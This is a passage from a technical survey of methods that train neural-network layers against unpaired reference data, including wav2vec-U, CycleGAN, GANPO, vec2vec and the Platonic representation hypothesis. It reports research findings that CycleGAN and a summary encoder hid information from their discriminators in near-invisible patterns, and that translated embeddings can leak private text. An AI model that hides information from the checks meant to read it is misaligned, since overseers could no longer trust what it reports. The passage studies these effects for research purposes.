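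## Comparing an intermediate layer with unpaired real examples

Sometimes a designer knows what format an intermediate layer should have and has many real examples in that format, but cannot match them to inputs. For example, a speech recogniser might turn audio into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, and then into words. Software can convert any book into phoneme sequences, which can serve as reference samples even if nobody has read the book aloud.

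These reference samples carry much more information than random draws from a chosen prior. In English text, "h" often follows "t", but "q" almost never does. A network that confuses two letters or sounds will break patterns like this, and a discriminator can learn to detect these errors.

### Output distribution matching

Supervised learning looks for a function F that satisfies F(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every labelled pair of an input and an output. Sutskever, Jozefowicz and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Principled Unsupervised Learning*, proposed a condition that needs no pairs:

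Distr[F(x)] = Distr[y]

This condition is called output distribution matching, and the mismatch is measured as KL(Distr[y] ‖ Distr[F(x)]), where Distr means "distribution". In practice, a discriminator can replace this formula.

Some wrong functions also satisfy the condition, as with any distribution matching. If F classifies single handwritten digits and all ten are equally common, it can swap the labels 3 and 7, or relabel the digits in any other consistent way, and still match the distribution. If the digits come in sequences with rich patterns, most wrong relabelings produce sequences that never occur. Sutskever and colleagues therefore expect the method to be useful only when the space of possible outputs is very large, as it is for sentences.

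They tested this on a kind of cipher. They replaced each letter of *The Origin of Species* with a fixed digit, then replaced each digit with a random MNIST image of it. A discriminator compared runs of 20 predicted digits with runs of 20 digits from the text. The discriminator alone was not enough to train an accurate classifier. When they also labelled four of the images, the error rate fell to 4.7%, but with only two labels it was 72%. Four labels cannot cover all ten digits, so most of the information must have come from the text. The labels probably helped prevent the classifier from consistently mistaking one digit for another.

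Training with the discriminator was also very sensitive to the learning rates. As an alternative, Sutskever and colleagues used a pair of autoencoders that share their inner layers. The pair solved simple letter and word ciphers without labels, but failed to match English words with Spanish ones when each autoencoder learned from books in a different language. In another test, one version correctly matched two sets of digit images but turned every image into its negative, and the researchers did not understand why.

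### Body poses from photographs

*End-to-end Recovery of Human Shape and Pose* (Kanazawa, Black and colleagues, 2017) trained a network to estimate a person's 3D pose from one photograph. The network's intermediate layer has 85 numbers: 69 for the rotations of 23 joints, 10 for body shape, and 6 for viewpoint and scale. A fixed body model turns the pose and shape into a complete 3D surface.

People can easily mark where the joints appear in a photograph, but they cannot measure the joints' rotations from it. Training therefore uses a reprojection loss, which projects the predicted 3D joints onto the photograph and adds up their distances from the marked positions, ignoring hidden joints.

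The reprojection loss doesn't determine the depth of each joint. If a forearm is 25 cm long but its ends appear only 20 cm apart in the picture, the wrist must be 15 cm nearer to the camera than the elbow or 15 cm further away, since 20² + 15² = 25². Both positions give the same reprojection loss, even if one of them would require the elbow to bend backwards.

The discriminators supply the missing knowledge of which poses and shapes are possible for a human body. Their real examples include about 720,000 body poses from motion-capture recordings, and these poses do not have to match any of the photographs. Kanazawa and colleagues used 25 small discriminators: one for each of the 23 joints, one for all the joints together and one for body shape. A discriminator for a single joint is easier to train because it only has to learn that joint's range of movement. Without this division, the network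 did not learn to produce realistic poses and shapes.

The table shows the average error in joint positions after aligning the predicted skeleton with the true one. Human3.6M is a laboratory benchmark, and MPI-INF-3DHP includes outdoor scenes and a wider range of poses.

| Training data | Human3.6M | MPI-INF-3DHP |
|---|---|---|
| Some photographs paired with 3D poses | 56.8 mm | 89.8 mm |
| No pairs | 66.5 mm | 113.2 mm |

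The best earlier method that produced the same kind of body model had an error of 80.7 mm on Human3.6M. The first test somewhat favours the unpaired network, because the network's reference samples included poses from the benchmark's training subjects.

When trained with neither the discriminators nor paired 3D data, the network produced what Kanazawa and colleagues call "monsters", with impossible poses and shapes. The monsters' joints still projected almost exactly onto the right points in the photograph. The discriminators alone could not have solved the problem either, because they never receive the photograph. Kanazawa and colleagues say their network hardly suffered from mode collapse, the tendency of a GAN to produce only a few kinds of output, because the photographs showed many different poses and the reprojection loss required the network to match them all.

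### Summaries as a readable code

The same approach can make an autoencoder's code readable. In *Learning to Encode Text as Human-Readable Summaries using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Wang and Lee (2018) trained an encoder to turn the first sentence of a news article into a much shorter sequence of words, and a decoder to recover the original sentence from it. The discriminator's real examples were headlines, with no record of which headline belonged to which article.

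The reconstruction loss trains the model to put the article's main information into the words, and the discriminator trains it to make them read like a headline. Wang and Lee found that the words stopped looking like human writing when reconstruction had too much weight, and sometimes had nothing to do with the article when it had too little.

Because words are discrete, a gradient cannot pass through the choice of a word. Wang and Lee instead used reinforcement learning, sampling words and making the samples that scored well more likely. One of their discriminators gives a score sᵢ after each word, and the reward for word i is the change in score, sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁. If a second "arrested" makes a headline ungrammatical, the score drops at that word, so the encoder learns which word caused the problem.

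They evaluated the summaries with ROUGE-1, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words a summary shares with a human one.

| Method | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| First eight words of the article | 21.9 |
| Encoder before adversarial training | 21.3 |
| Unpaired headlines | 28.1 |
| Unpaired headlines and 500,000 labelled pairs | 33.3 |
| 3.8 million labelled pairs only | 33.2 |

Unpaired headlines thus helped a lot, though less than pairs did. The setup in the fourth row is perhaps more useful in practice, since it matches full supervision with about an eighth of the labels.

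ROUGE-1 does not measure whether a summary is true or even grammatical. One article reported that the FBI had arrested a father and son with suspected links to al-Qaeda. A version of the system trained with a different discriminator produced "fbi arrested in father son with al-qaeda links". This shares many words with the article, but it is garbled and omits "suspected". A decoder may be able to reconstruct most of a sentence from a code that misstates an important part of it.

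### Phonemes from audio

Baevski, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Speech Recognition*, applied output distribution matching to real speech. Their system, wav2vec-U, recognises phonemes as follows:

1. It runs the audio through wav2vec 2.0, a network trained on unlabelled speech, and takes the activations of one of its middle layers.
2. It sorts the activations into 128 clusters and starts a new segment of audio whenever the cluster changes.
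3. A generator assigns a probability to each phoneme for each segment. If neighbouring segments have the same most likely phoneme, the system merges them.
4. A discriminator compares the resulting phoneme sequences with sequences made from unrelated text.

There is no reconstruction loss. Two penalties discourage the generator from changing its output abruptly between neighbouring segments and from using only a few phonemes, but neither measures whether a phoneme matches the sound.

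wav2vec-U relies largely on the generator's simplicity to keep its output faithful to the recording. A large generator that received a whole recording could turn it into a fluent but unrelated sentence, and the discriminator would not penalise the mismatch. The generator in wav2vec-U has only about 90,000 adjustable weights and uses four segments at a time, and training does not change the wav2vec 2.0 features it receives. It must therefore treat similar sounds in similar ways wherever they occur, which leaves it few ways to produce realistic sequences other than by recognising the phonemes.

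The reference samples also have to resemble correct transcriptions in small details. Recordings contain silences that text lacks, so Baevski and colleagues removed most silences from the audio and inserted silence markers into the text. When they left the silences in the audio, the phoneme error rate rose from 21.4% to 29.3%. In an early version without a silence marker, the generator used one of the phonemes to represent silence.

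The table shows the English results. TIMIT is a small collection of recordings. The text in its "matched" test consists of the recordings' own transcripts with the pairing removed, while the text in its "unmatched" test excludes those transcripts. Librispeech is a larger collection, made from audiobooks, and the figures are for its harder test set.

| Test | Best earlier unsupervised system | wav2vec-U, adversarial training only | wav2vec-U, final |
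|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT, matched (phoneme errors) | 26.1% | 16.6% | 11.3% |
| TIMIT, unmatched (phoneme errors) | 33.1% | 24.4% | 18.6% |
| Librispeech (word errors) | – | 18.0% | 5.9% |

The final Librispeech result was close to the best supervised systems of 2019. Much of the improvement came from self-training, which uses the system's own transcripts as labels to train another recogniser. This lowered the Librispeech error from 18.0% to 6.5%, and a stronger language model lowered it to 5.9%. Training with the discriminator made the first transcripts good enough for ordinary supervised training to begin.

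The method also needs little data. About ten hours of audio or 3,000 sentences of text gave nearly the same accuracy as the full collections. In Swahili, wav2vec-U got 32.2% of words wrong, compared with 27.4% for an older supervised system.

Baevski and colleagues did use some human knowledge. They chose which layer of wav2vec 2.0 to use by training phoneme recognisers on labelled speech, although they used the same layer for languages without labels. They also relied on pronunciation software to convert text into phonemes, which many languages lack. But they chose without using labels among their 40 training runs for each language, preferring runs whose output was fluent and used most of the phonemes. On TIMIT, this raised the error by only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points compared with choosing by labels.

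*Towards End-to-end Unsupervised Speech Recognition* (2022) describes a second version, which ties the generator more directly to the audio by adding a loss for predicting labels derived automatically from the sound.

### When unpaired speech recognition is possible

Unpaired speech and text may not be enough to determine the right transcription. *A Theory of Unsupervised Speech Recognition* (Wang, Hasegawa-Johnson and Yoo, 2023) derives conditions under which a recogniser can learn it and tests them on artificial languages. *Sequence-Level Unsupervised Training in Speech Recognition* (Yang, Barkoczi and colleagues, 2026) examines how many errors to expect if training ends before the distributions match perfectly. It analyses a model that works in the opposite direction, generating sounds from text, and compares those sounds with real speech.

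One of the guarantee's two conditions is that each sound depends only on the phoneme at that position, and in the same way at every position. Real speech meets this condition only approximately, because neighbouring phonemes affect each other's pronunciation.

The second condition concerns how often each phoneme occurs at each position in a sentence. Suppose a language has only two phonemes, A and B. A makes up 80% of first phonemes and 30% of second phonemes. A microphone records a hiss in 74% of first positions and 34% of second positions. If A produces a hiss with probability a and B with probability b, then

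0.8a + 0.2b = 0.74
0.3a + 0.7b = 0.34

The only solution is a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, so A is usually the hiss. But if each phoneme made up half of both positions, both equations would be 0.5a + 0.5b = 0.5. Swapping the values of a and b would then fit the recordings equally well, so nobody could tell which phoneme was the hiss.

In general, let P be the table of frequencies, with a row for each position and a column for each phoneme. The condition is that P has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. Yang and colleagues then prove that

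D ≤ N² · ‖P⁺‖₁ · Σ |pr(x) − q(x)|

D is an upper limit on how far the model's error rate can exceed that of the best possible recogniser. N is the length of the sequences, P⁺ is a matrix that undoes P, and the sum measures the total difference between pr, the real distribution of sound sequences, and q, the model's distribution. If the two distributions match exactly, the model is as accurate as the best possible recogniser.

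The guarantee is weak when the match is imperfect. The norm of P⁺ is large when P nearly fails the condition, and P's smallest singular value, one measure of how far it is from failing, was only about 0.0003 for the Librispeech transcripts. If that value applied to sequences of 40 phonemes, the factor multiplying the difference would be more than 800,000. The theorem therefore explains why a perfect match would be enough, but not why wav2vec-U works as well as it does with an imperfect one.

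Yang and colleagues also show that neither condition can simply be dropped. Their counterexample for the second is a language in which each phoneme is independent of its neighbours. Real languages have patterns between neighbouring phonemes, which can identify the symbols even when symbol frequencies are the same at every position.

### Finding "fnord" without labels

*The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* (Pickett, Nain and colleagues, 2025) showed that those patterns can help designers build a specific concept into a system without knowing what form its inputs will take. A beaver raised in a house may try to build a dam out of household objects, so its instinct cannot depend on the exact appearance of branches and mud. Similarly, a designer might want a robot to have a built-in concept of "trash" without knowing what sensors it will have.

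Their test case was the word "fnord", from the *Illuminatus!* novels. A network received about two million images of handwritten letters, in the order in which the letters appear in Wikipedia. The researchers had scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, so the shapes of letters were no help. The network had to detect when the images for f, n, o, r and d appeared in a row, without labels for any of the images.

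The only built-in knowledge was a table of bigram frequencies, which gives the probability that each letter follows each other letter. For example, "h" follows "t" about 14% of the time. An encoder turns image i into a probability eᵢⱼ for each letter j. Applying the table to the previous image's probabilities gives a second prediction, dᵢⱼ, for the same image. Training makes the two agree by minimising

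L = −(1/B) Σᵢ log Σⱼ dᵢⱼ · eᵢⱼ / Σₖ eₖⱼ

where B is the number of images in the batch. The fraction eᵢⱼ / Σₖ eₖⱼ is image i's share of all the probability that the encoder gives to letter j in the batch. The inner sum is therefore the chance of picking out image i by guessing a letter from the table's prediction and then choosing one of the images that the encoder assigns to that letter. If the encoder ignores its input and gives every image the same probabilities, each share is 1/B and the loss is log B, which is no better than choosing an image at random.

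| What the encoder learned from | Letters identified | "Fnord" detection |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram frequencies | 82.1% | 99.9% |
| Single-letter frequencies | 4.5% | 64.1% |
| Labels | 82.3% | – |
| Random guessing | 3.8% | 50% |

With bigram frequencies, the encoder did about as well as the same small network trained with labels. Single-letter frequencies were almost useless. The letters "l" and "h", for instance, are almost equally common in the Wikipedia text, so the encoder needs the neighbouring letters to distinguish them. The method was also 99.1% accurate on average for 2,000 other words and random strings.

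The encoder did less well when photographs of objects stood for the letters, such as apples for "a" and beds for "f". It identified only 23.8% of the images, compared with 33.4% for a network trained with labels, but it still detected "fnord" with 85.5% accuracy. A five-letter word gives the detector several chances to find a mismatch.

As in Sutskever and colleagues' experiment, the difficulty was finding the right solution among many wrong ones. Most training runs got stuck with the wrong letters, so Pickett and colleagues ran 64 and kept the one with the lowest training loss. Choosing a run this way requires no labels.

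This method uses no discriminator, and its reference data amount to a table of 676 numbers. It shows that relationships between symbols can give each symbol its meaning. Pickett and colleagues suspect this also holds for richer concepts. For example, a robot that mistook dogs for trash would have trouble finding anything to match "leash" or "tail". They have not tested this. A similar table for 30,000 words would need 900 million entries.

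### Speech recognition in 2026

Recent work on unpaired speech recognition has also moved away from discriminators. *Unsupervised Speech Recognition with N-Skipgram and Positional Unigram Matching* (Wang, Hasegawa-Johnson and Yoo, 2024) cites the instability of adversarial training as a reason. Its system directly matches how often each symbol occurs at each position and how often pairs of symbols occur a few places apart.

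*Unsupervised Speech Recognition at the Syllable Level* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach with SylCipher, which uses syllables instead of phonemes and needs no pronunciation software. SylCipher first trains one small encoder to fill in missing syllables in both speech and text. The encoder's limited capacity encourages it to represent speech and text in the same way. Later in training, SylCipher also matches the frequencies of syllables and pairs of syllables.

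The table compares error rates before self-training, with English errors counted in characters and the others in phonemes. None of these systems used pronunciation software.

| Language | wav2vec-U | Syllable frequencies only | SylCipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, matched text | 35.6% | 35.5% | 21.8% |
| English, unmatched text | 43.3% | 57.7% | 35.9% |
| Mandarin | 74.9% | 28.4% | 26.9% |
| Cantonese | 75.7% | 36.6% | 35.0% |
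| Taigi | 69.0% | 37.3% | 35.5% |

The discriminator failed on the three Chinese languages, but the comparison changed both the method and the unit of text. The wav2vec-U baseline used individual letters, while the other two methods used syllables, which suit these languages much better because one written character usually corresponds to one syllable. A discriminator that judged syllables might have done better too.

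Adversarial systems still perform better in English, where good pronunciation software exists. Wang and colleagues list error rates of 13.3% for wav2vec-U and 8.3% for REBORN, a 2024 system that improves on it. Both use phonemes and unmatched text. SylCipher's error rate is 33.3% even after self-training. The actual gap may be larger, because Baevski and colleagues reported the 13.3% as a word error rate, which is usually higher than the character error rate for the same transcripts.

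The methods without discriminators depend just as much on suitable reference samples. Wang and colleagues trained a recogniser on audiobooks using syllable frequencies, and replaced part of the reference text with other kinds of writing. Replacing half of it with news raised the error from 33.0% to 39.4%. Replacing a quarter with image captions raised the error only to 37.0%, but replacing half raised it to 75.6%. When the correct transcripts and the reference text have different distributions, matching the distributions pushes the recogniser away from the correct transcripts.

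### Translation without paired sentences

Unsupervised machine translation partly inspired Baevski and colleagues. By their account, it began with word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words according to the contexts in which they appear. A linear map converted the embeddings of one language into the space of another, and a discriminator predicted which language each embedding came from. The map was trained to make the discriminator misclassify the embeddings, and nearby embeddings then gave fairly good word translations. This works because words have similar relationships in different languages. Vec2vec, which translates between the embeddings of different text encoders, relies on a similar idea.

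To translate whole sentences, researchers started from the matched word embeddings and trained one encoder and decoder to repair corrupted sentences in both languages. They then improved the system by back-translation, in which the current system translates a real French sentence into English and is trained to translate that English back into the original French. Even if the English is clumsy, the French target is a real sentence. People can check these systems against human translations, but they could not do so for a language that nobody can translate, as in Christiano's Klingon example.

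### Tying the layer to its input

Most of these successes occur because the reference samples have a rich structure that a wrong answer is likely to break, and because something else in the training ties each output to its own input. The strength of that tie depends on how freely the rest of the network can interpret the layer.

In the pose system, the body model and the projection are fixed, so the encoder cannot change how its output is interpreted. A number that represents the angle of the left knee always bends the left knee, and the encoder cannot use it to record the colour of someone's shirt. This is partly why the pose layer keeps its meaning during training. A learned decoder, by contrast, can adapt to whatever code the encoder uses. Training may then produce a code that only that decoder can interpret, because such a code can still lower the reconstruction loss.

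### Hidden information in CycleGAN

CycleGAN, a 2017 method for converting one kind of image into another without pairs, is the best-known example. One network, G, might turn aerial photographs into street maps, while another, H, turns maps into photographs. A discriminator for each kind of image judges whether the results look real. The method also requires cycle consistency, which means that converting an image and then converting it back should recover the original. For a photograph x, this adds the loss

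‖H(G(x)) − x‖

and there is a similar loss for maps. The map G(x) is therefore an intermediate layer with a known format. It has real maps as reference samples and a reconstruction loss to tie it to the photograph, just as the summary system has.

A street map leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Two buildings with the same outline can have different roofs, so H could not recover both roofs from maps that showed only the outlines. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) found that the networks recovered such details anyway. In one example, small dark marks on a white roof were missing from the generated map but reappeared in the right places in the reconstructed photograph.

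G had encoded the details in the map as a fine-grained pattern that people could hardly see. Adding a little random noise to the map damaged the reconstruction. Chu and colleagues could also take an unrelated map, change it almost imperceptibly and make H produce a photograph of their choice. H's output therefore depended much more on the hidden pattern than on the visible roads and buildings.

An image has plenty of room for such a pattern. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers. If G hides one bit in each number by either leaving it unchanged or raising it by one of 256 brightness levels, the map can carry about 24 kilobytes, enough for a compressed photograph of the same dimensions.

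A low reconstruction loss therefore shows that the layer contains the information, but not that people can read it. A perfect discriminator would detect the pattern, since real maps do not contain it, but CycleGAN's discriminators evidently did not prevent it.

Wang and Lee found the same problem in their summary system. When they gave the decoder the encoder's full list of word probabilities, the encoder hid information about the article in those probabilities, and the words sampled from them made little sense. They solved this by giving the decoder only the sampled words. With a vocabulary of 15,000 words, an eight-word summary can carry at most 111 bits, or about 14 bytes. That is far less than an image can carry, although an encoder could still hide information in its choice between two synonyms.

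## Comparing activations with those of another network or of people

Real examples of summaries and street maps are easy to collect because people already use those formats. The last hidden layer of a language model has no such format, and nobody has a collection of good activations for it. But a second trained network can produce activations in any quantity, and people can provide a reference through brain recordings or judgements of which things are alike.

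### GANPO and its two discriminators

Developers often fine-tune a language model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. A common method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, trains a model, known as the policy, alongside a frozen copy of its starting version, the reference model. The policy minimises

−log σ(β log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)])

where π(y⁺) and π(y⁻) are the probabilities that the policy gives to the preferred and rejected answers, π_ref gives the reference model's probabilities, and β is a constant, here 0.1. At the start the two models agree, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If the policy later makes the preferred answer e² times as likely as the reference model does, and the rejected answer e³ times less likely, the loss falls to −log σ(0.5), or 0.47.

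DPO compares the model being trained with a reference model only through the probabilities they give to words. Jiang and colleagues argue that this is a crude measure of how much a model has changed. "Hi there" shares no words with "Good morning to you" but means nearly the same, while "Hit there" differs from "Hi there" by one letter and means something else. Their method, GANPO, adds a comparison of hidden states.

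At each training step, both models process the prompt twice, once with the preferred answer and once with the rejected one. This gives four sets of final-layer activations, and each discriminator learns to rank three of them.

| Discriminator | Highest score | Middle score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| For preferred answers | Reference model, preferred answer | Policy, preferred answer | Reference model, rejected answer |
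| For rejected answers | Reference model, rejected answer | Policy, rejected answer | Reference model, preferred answer |

Jiang and colleagues use two discriminators because the preferred and rejected answers may form separate populations that a single discriminator would handle badly. Both discriminators use a relativistic loss, which scores each sample against the average of the other group. The policy learns to raise its scores while minimising the DPO loss.

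Both models read the same text, so a discriminator can tell them apart only by how they represent an answer, not by what it says. The reference model supplies an exact target for every input, which is unusual for a hidden layer, but regressing towards that target would be counterproductive. A language model computes its next-word probabilities from its final layer, so unless its output weights changed, a policy that matched every activation would make the same predictions as the reference model and learn nothing from people's preferences. Matching only the overall distribution of activations lets those for individual answers change somewhat.

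### What the discriminators improved

Jiang and colleagues trained two small open models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a fixed set of answers. AI judges tend to favour long answers, so the length-controlled win rate corrects for this. SimPO is a method similar to DPO that needs no reference model.

| Model | Method | Win rate, without → with GANPO | Length-controlled win rate, without → with GANPO |
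|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | DPO | 22.8% → 24.2% | 27.8% → 29.7% |
| Gemma2-2B | SimPO | 30.7% → 31.4% | 36.0% → 36.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 33.9% → 35.2% | 32.3% → 33.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | SimPO | 44.1% → 46.1% | 48.3% → 50.5% |

GANPO helped in all four comparisons, by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues give no error margins, so the smallest gains could be noise. Scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and factual accuracy barely changed. GANPO added less than 4% to DPO's training time on the smaller model but 50% to SimPO's, probably because SimPO does not otherwise need to run a reference model.

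The type of discriminator made a large difference. These are the results for the smaller model with DPO:

| Discriminator | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 27.8% |
| Fixed, based on mean squared error | 23.0% | 27.0% |
| Simple feed-forward network | 22.7% | 27.5% |
| Transformer | 24.2% | 29.7% |

The transformer takes in the activations for a whole answer, relates distant parts of it to each other, and then produces a single score. The simpler discriminators did no better than plain DPO, so the benefit seems to depend on scoring the sequence as a whole.

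GANPO's advantage over DPO was clearest when Jiang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its words more randomly. Between temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0, the DPO model's accuracy on a test of whether answers follow explicit instructions fell by nearly 20%, while the GANPO model's fell less.

They also used the discriminator to score answers. They trained an ordinary reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer, on the same data, and compared both models' scores with those of a much stronger reward model. At a temperature of 1.5, the correlation with the stronger model's scores was 0.59 for the discriminator and 0.14 for the ordinary reward model. At 2.0, the correlations were 0.52 and −0.50, so the ordinary reward model tended to give worse answers higher scores.

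Jiang and colleagues conclude that the discriminator captures meaning instead of surface patterns. Text sampled at these temperatures is often incoherent, however, so a simpler possible explanation is that the discriminator has learned what the reference model's states normally look like and ranks answers by coherence alone. Ranking by coherence would be useful, but it would not show that the discriminator detects what people want.

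### Why the reference is not a stronger model

The reference samples define what counts as good, but Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for not taking them from the best model available. Running a large teacher model at every step would take a lot of compute, whereas DPO already needs the reference model. They also expect that a stronger model's activations would look so different from the policy's that a discriminator could separate them by superficial differences of style. The discriminator would quickly become almost perfect, and the policy would get little useful gradient. Jiang and colleagues did not test this with a teacher model, but Arjovsky and Bottou found the same problem with image generators.

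The reference model is a suitable choice because the adversarial loss has a limited purpose. DPO trains the policy to prefer better answers, while the discriminators keep its hidden states within the range of well-formed language. The reference model's hidden states can represent that range well even if its answers are mediocre.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that if the reference model is badly misaligned or its hidden states are poorly organised, the policy may be unable to move far enough from it and may inherit its flaws. A discriminator cannot detect a flaw that every reference sample shares, because it learns to treat the flaw as a sign that a sample is real.

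The policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so each unit starts with the same role in both. A separately trained teacher would cause a further difficulty, because two unrelated networks may store the same information in different mixtures of units, as in the earlier example of cat and dog counts. A designer would need a way to translate between the two networks before comparing them.

### vec2vec

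Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, used discriminators to learn this kind of translation between text encoders, whose embeddings typically contain 768 numbers. Their method, vec2vec, learns to convert one encoder's embeddings into another's without changing either encoder. It trains on embeddings from both encoders, but never on two embeddings of the same passage.

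An adapter for each encoder converts its embeddings into a shared code, and a second adapter converts the code back into that encoder's format. To translate, vec2vec uses the first encoder's input adapter and the second encoder's output adapter. Training combines four kinds of loss:

- Discriminators compare translated embeddings with real ones, and other discriminators judge the shared codes.
- A reconstruction loss requires an embedding to survive conversion into the shared code and back.
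- A cycle loss requires it to survive translation into the other encoder's format and back.
- A geometry loss keeps the similarities between embeddings the same after translation.

Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on a million short passages for each encoder, with no overlap between the two sets. To test it, they translated the embedding of a new passage and checked whether the closest of 8,192 real embeddings was the one for the same passage. Across 20 combinations of five text encoders, the closest embedding was the correct one 82% to 100% of the time. Without translation, the match rate was 0% for encoders built on different base models. Encoders built on the same base model were often compatible already, so their high scores are weak evidence that vec2vec works.

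The discriminators were necessary but not sufficient. One translator was 91% accurate when trained with every loss. When Jha and colleagues removed any one of the cycle loss, the geometry loss or the discriminators on the shared code, accuracy fell to 0% and the correct embedding ranked at about chance level.

Training was also unreliable. In a test with two unrelated encoders, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within the allotted time, so Jha and colleagues trained from several starting points and kept the best result. The translators did worse on unfamiliar material. Between unrelated encoders, accuracy on medical records ranged from 1% to 60%. With CLIP, an encoder trained on images and text, it ranged from 0% to 72%.

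Even imperfect translation creates a security risk. Someone who stole a database of embeddings from an unknown encoder could translate them into a known encoder's format and recover some of the text with existing tools. For some pairs of encoders, Jha and colleagues extracted information from up to 80% of a sample of company emails.

### The same result without a discriminator

As with any distribution matching, a translator could in principle pass every discriminator while giving each passage the embedding of a different passage. vec2vec usually matches them correctly because the passages are related to each other in similar ways in both encoders. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) uses those relationships directly, without a discriminator.

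The method first sorts each encoder's embeddings into about 20 clusters. It then looks for the matching of clusters that best preserves the similarities between them. Suppose there are only three clusters in each space:

| First encoder | Similarity | Second encoder | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters 1 and 2 | 0.6 | Clusters A and B | 0.1 |
| Clusters 1 and 3 | 0.3 | Clusters A and C | 0.6 |
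| Clusters 2 and 3 | 0.1 | Clusters B and C | 0.3 |

Cluster 1 is in the two highest similarities on the left, and C is in the two highest on the right, so 1 must correspond to C. Then 2 corresponds to A and 3 to B. For each possible matching, mini-vec2vec multiplies the similarities of corresponding pairs and adds the products, then chooses the matching with the highest total. The correct matching scores 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, while matching 1 to A, 2 to B and 3 to C scores 0.27. If all the similarities were equal, every matching would score the same and there would be no way to tell which was right.

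Clustering is partly random, so Dar repeats this step 30 times and combines the results. Each embedding then has a list of its similarities to the matched clusters. mini-vec2vec pairs each embedding from the first encoder with the average of the 50 embeddings from the second whose lists are most similar. Finally, it finds the rotation or reflection that best maps one side of these rough pairs to the other, and improves it by repeatedly finding new pairs and fitting again.

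On the same 20 combinations of encoders, mini-vec2vec was 96% to 100% accurate. For one of the hardest combinations, it raised accuracy from 82% to 96%. It used 60,000 passages, including those for testing, and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with one to seven days on a graphics processor for vec2vec. But Dar had to increase the number of clusters for one pair of encoders, and occasional runs still settled on a worse solution with about 90% accuracy.

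The discriminator was therefore not essential. Both methods depend on the encoders having nearly the same geometry, and when they do, a simple linear map is enough to translate between them.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The Platonic representation hypothesis, from 2024, offers an explanation for why separately trained encoders should have the same geometry. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) summarises it as the claim that networks' representations become more similar as the networks get larger, even for different kinds of data such as images and text, because they approach a single statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea that the objects people perceive are shadows of ideal forms.

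If the hypothesis is true, any sufficiently capable network approximates the representation that all such networks are approaching, and a designer could use its activations as a target for a hidden layer. Jha and colleagues argue for a stronger but narrower version, that networks with the same training objective and the same kind of data become similar enough that one can learn to translate between their representations without paired examples. Their results and Dar's support this for text encoders.

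Some later work supports convergence between different kinds of data. *Platonic Reasoning* (2026) connects an encoder for one kind of data to a text encoder with a single linear map, fitted on just ten pairs. The text encoder is a JEPA, one of a family of predictive methods that includes LeJEPA. The paper also cites a proof that JEPAs converge when each trains on only one kind of data, and *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) takes up the same question. Such a proof would apply to JEPAs, not to every network.

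The original evidence for convergence between images and text has not held up well. It came from a measure that takes a captioned image, finds the image's ten nearest neighbours using an image encoder and the caption's ten nearest neighbours using a language model, and counts the items that appear in both lists. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the original study chose neighbours from only 1,024 items. A collection that small may contain few other vehicles to match with a photograph of a car, so both models pick the same ones. In a larger collection, the image encoder can find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car.

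Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap between the two models' nearest neighbours fell from 13.5% with 1,024 items to 0.8% with 15 million, which is still far above chance. Pairs of image encoders, or of language models, stayed much more similar as the collection grew. The overlap between images and text remained stable only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, which suggests that the two share broad categories but organise the details differently.

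Gröger and colleagues found that some other measures give higher scores to wider networks even when their activations are unrelated, because the score expected by chance rises with the number of units divided by the number of samples. They also noted that researchers tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. For networks with 24 and 32 layers, they report the highest of 768 scores, which is likely to be high by chance.

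To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which image went with which caption, recalculated the score in the same way, and counted only the similarity that exceeded the shuffled scores. Most of the evidence for convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The networks' representations still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

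This correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the highest score over many layers can by itself remove a trend in overall geometry, so they consider the question open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the overall and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

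A designer who borrows activations can rely on the hypothesis most when both networks process the same kind of data. When the kinds of data differ, the reference network's broad categories will probably still be useful, but there is little reason to expect its finer distinctions to carry over. Even complete convergence would show only that the networks' representations match, which could be because their training data has the same gaps.

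*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) compared many image networks with human brain scans. The dimensions that the networks shared were also the ones that best matched the brain, and reducing a network to fewer than ten of them hardly affected its similarity to the brain.

### A classifier trained on human brains

People suggested using the brain as a reference before there was much evidence of this kind. In *Concept Safety*, Kaj_Sotala (2015) worried that an AI system might form concepts unlike human ones and so misunderstand even a simple instruction to stay inside a box.

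The suggestion builds on a method from neuroscience. Researchers train a classifier on brain scans of people looking at apples and bananas, then test it on scans of people touching them. If it still identifies the fruit, sight and touch must produce partly similar activity. Kaj_Sotala describes a 2011 experiment in which classifiers were trained on the brain activity of people reading words for tools and dwellings. For 8 of 12 participants, classifiers trained on other people's activity could identify which kind of object the participant was viewing in a drawing. This suggests that people represent such categories in similar ways.

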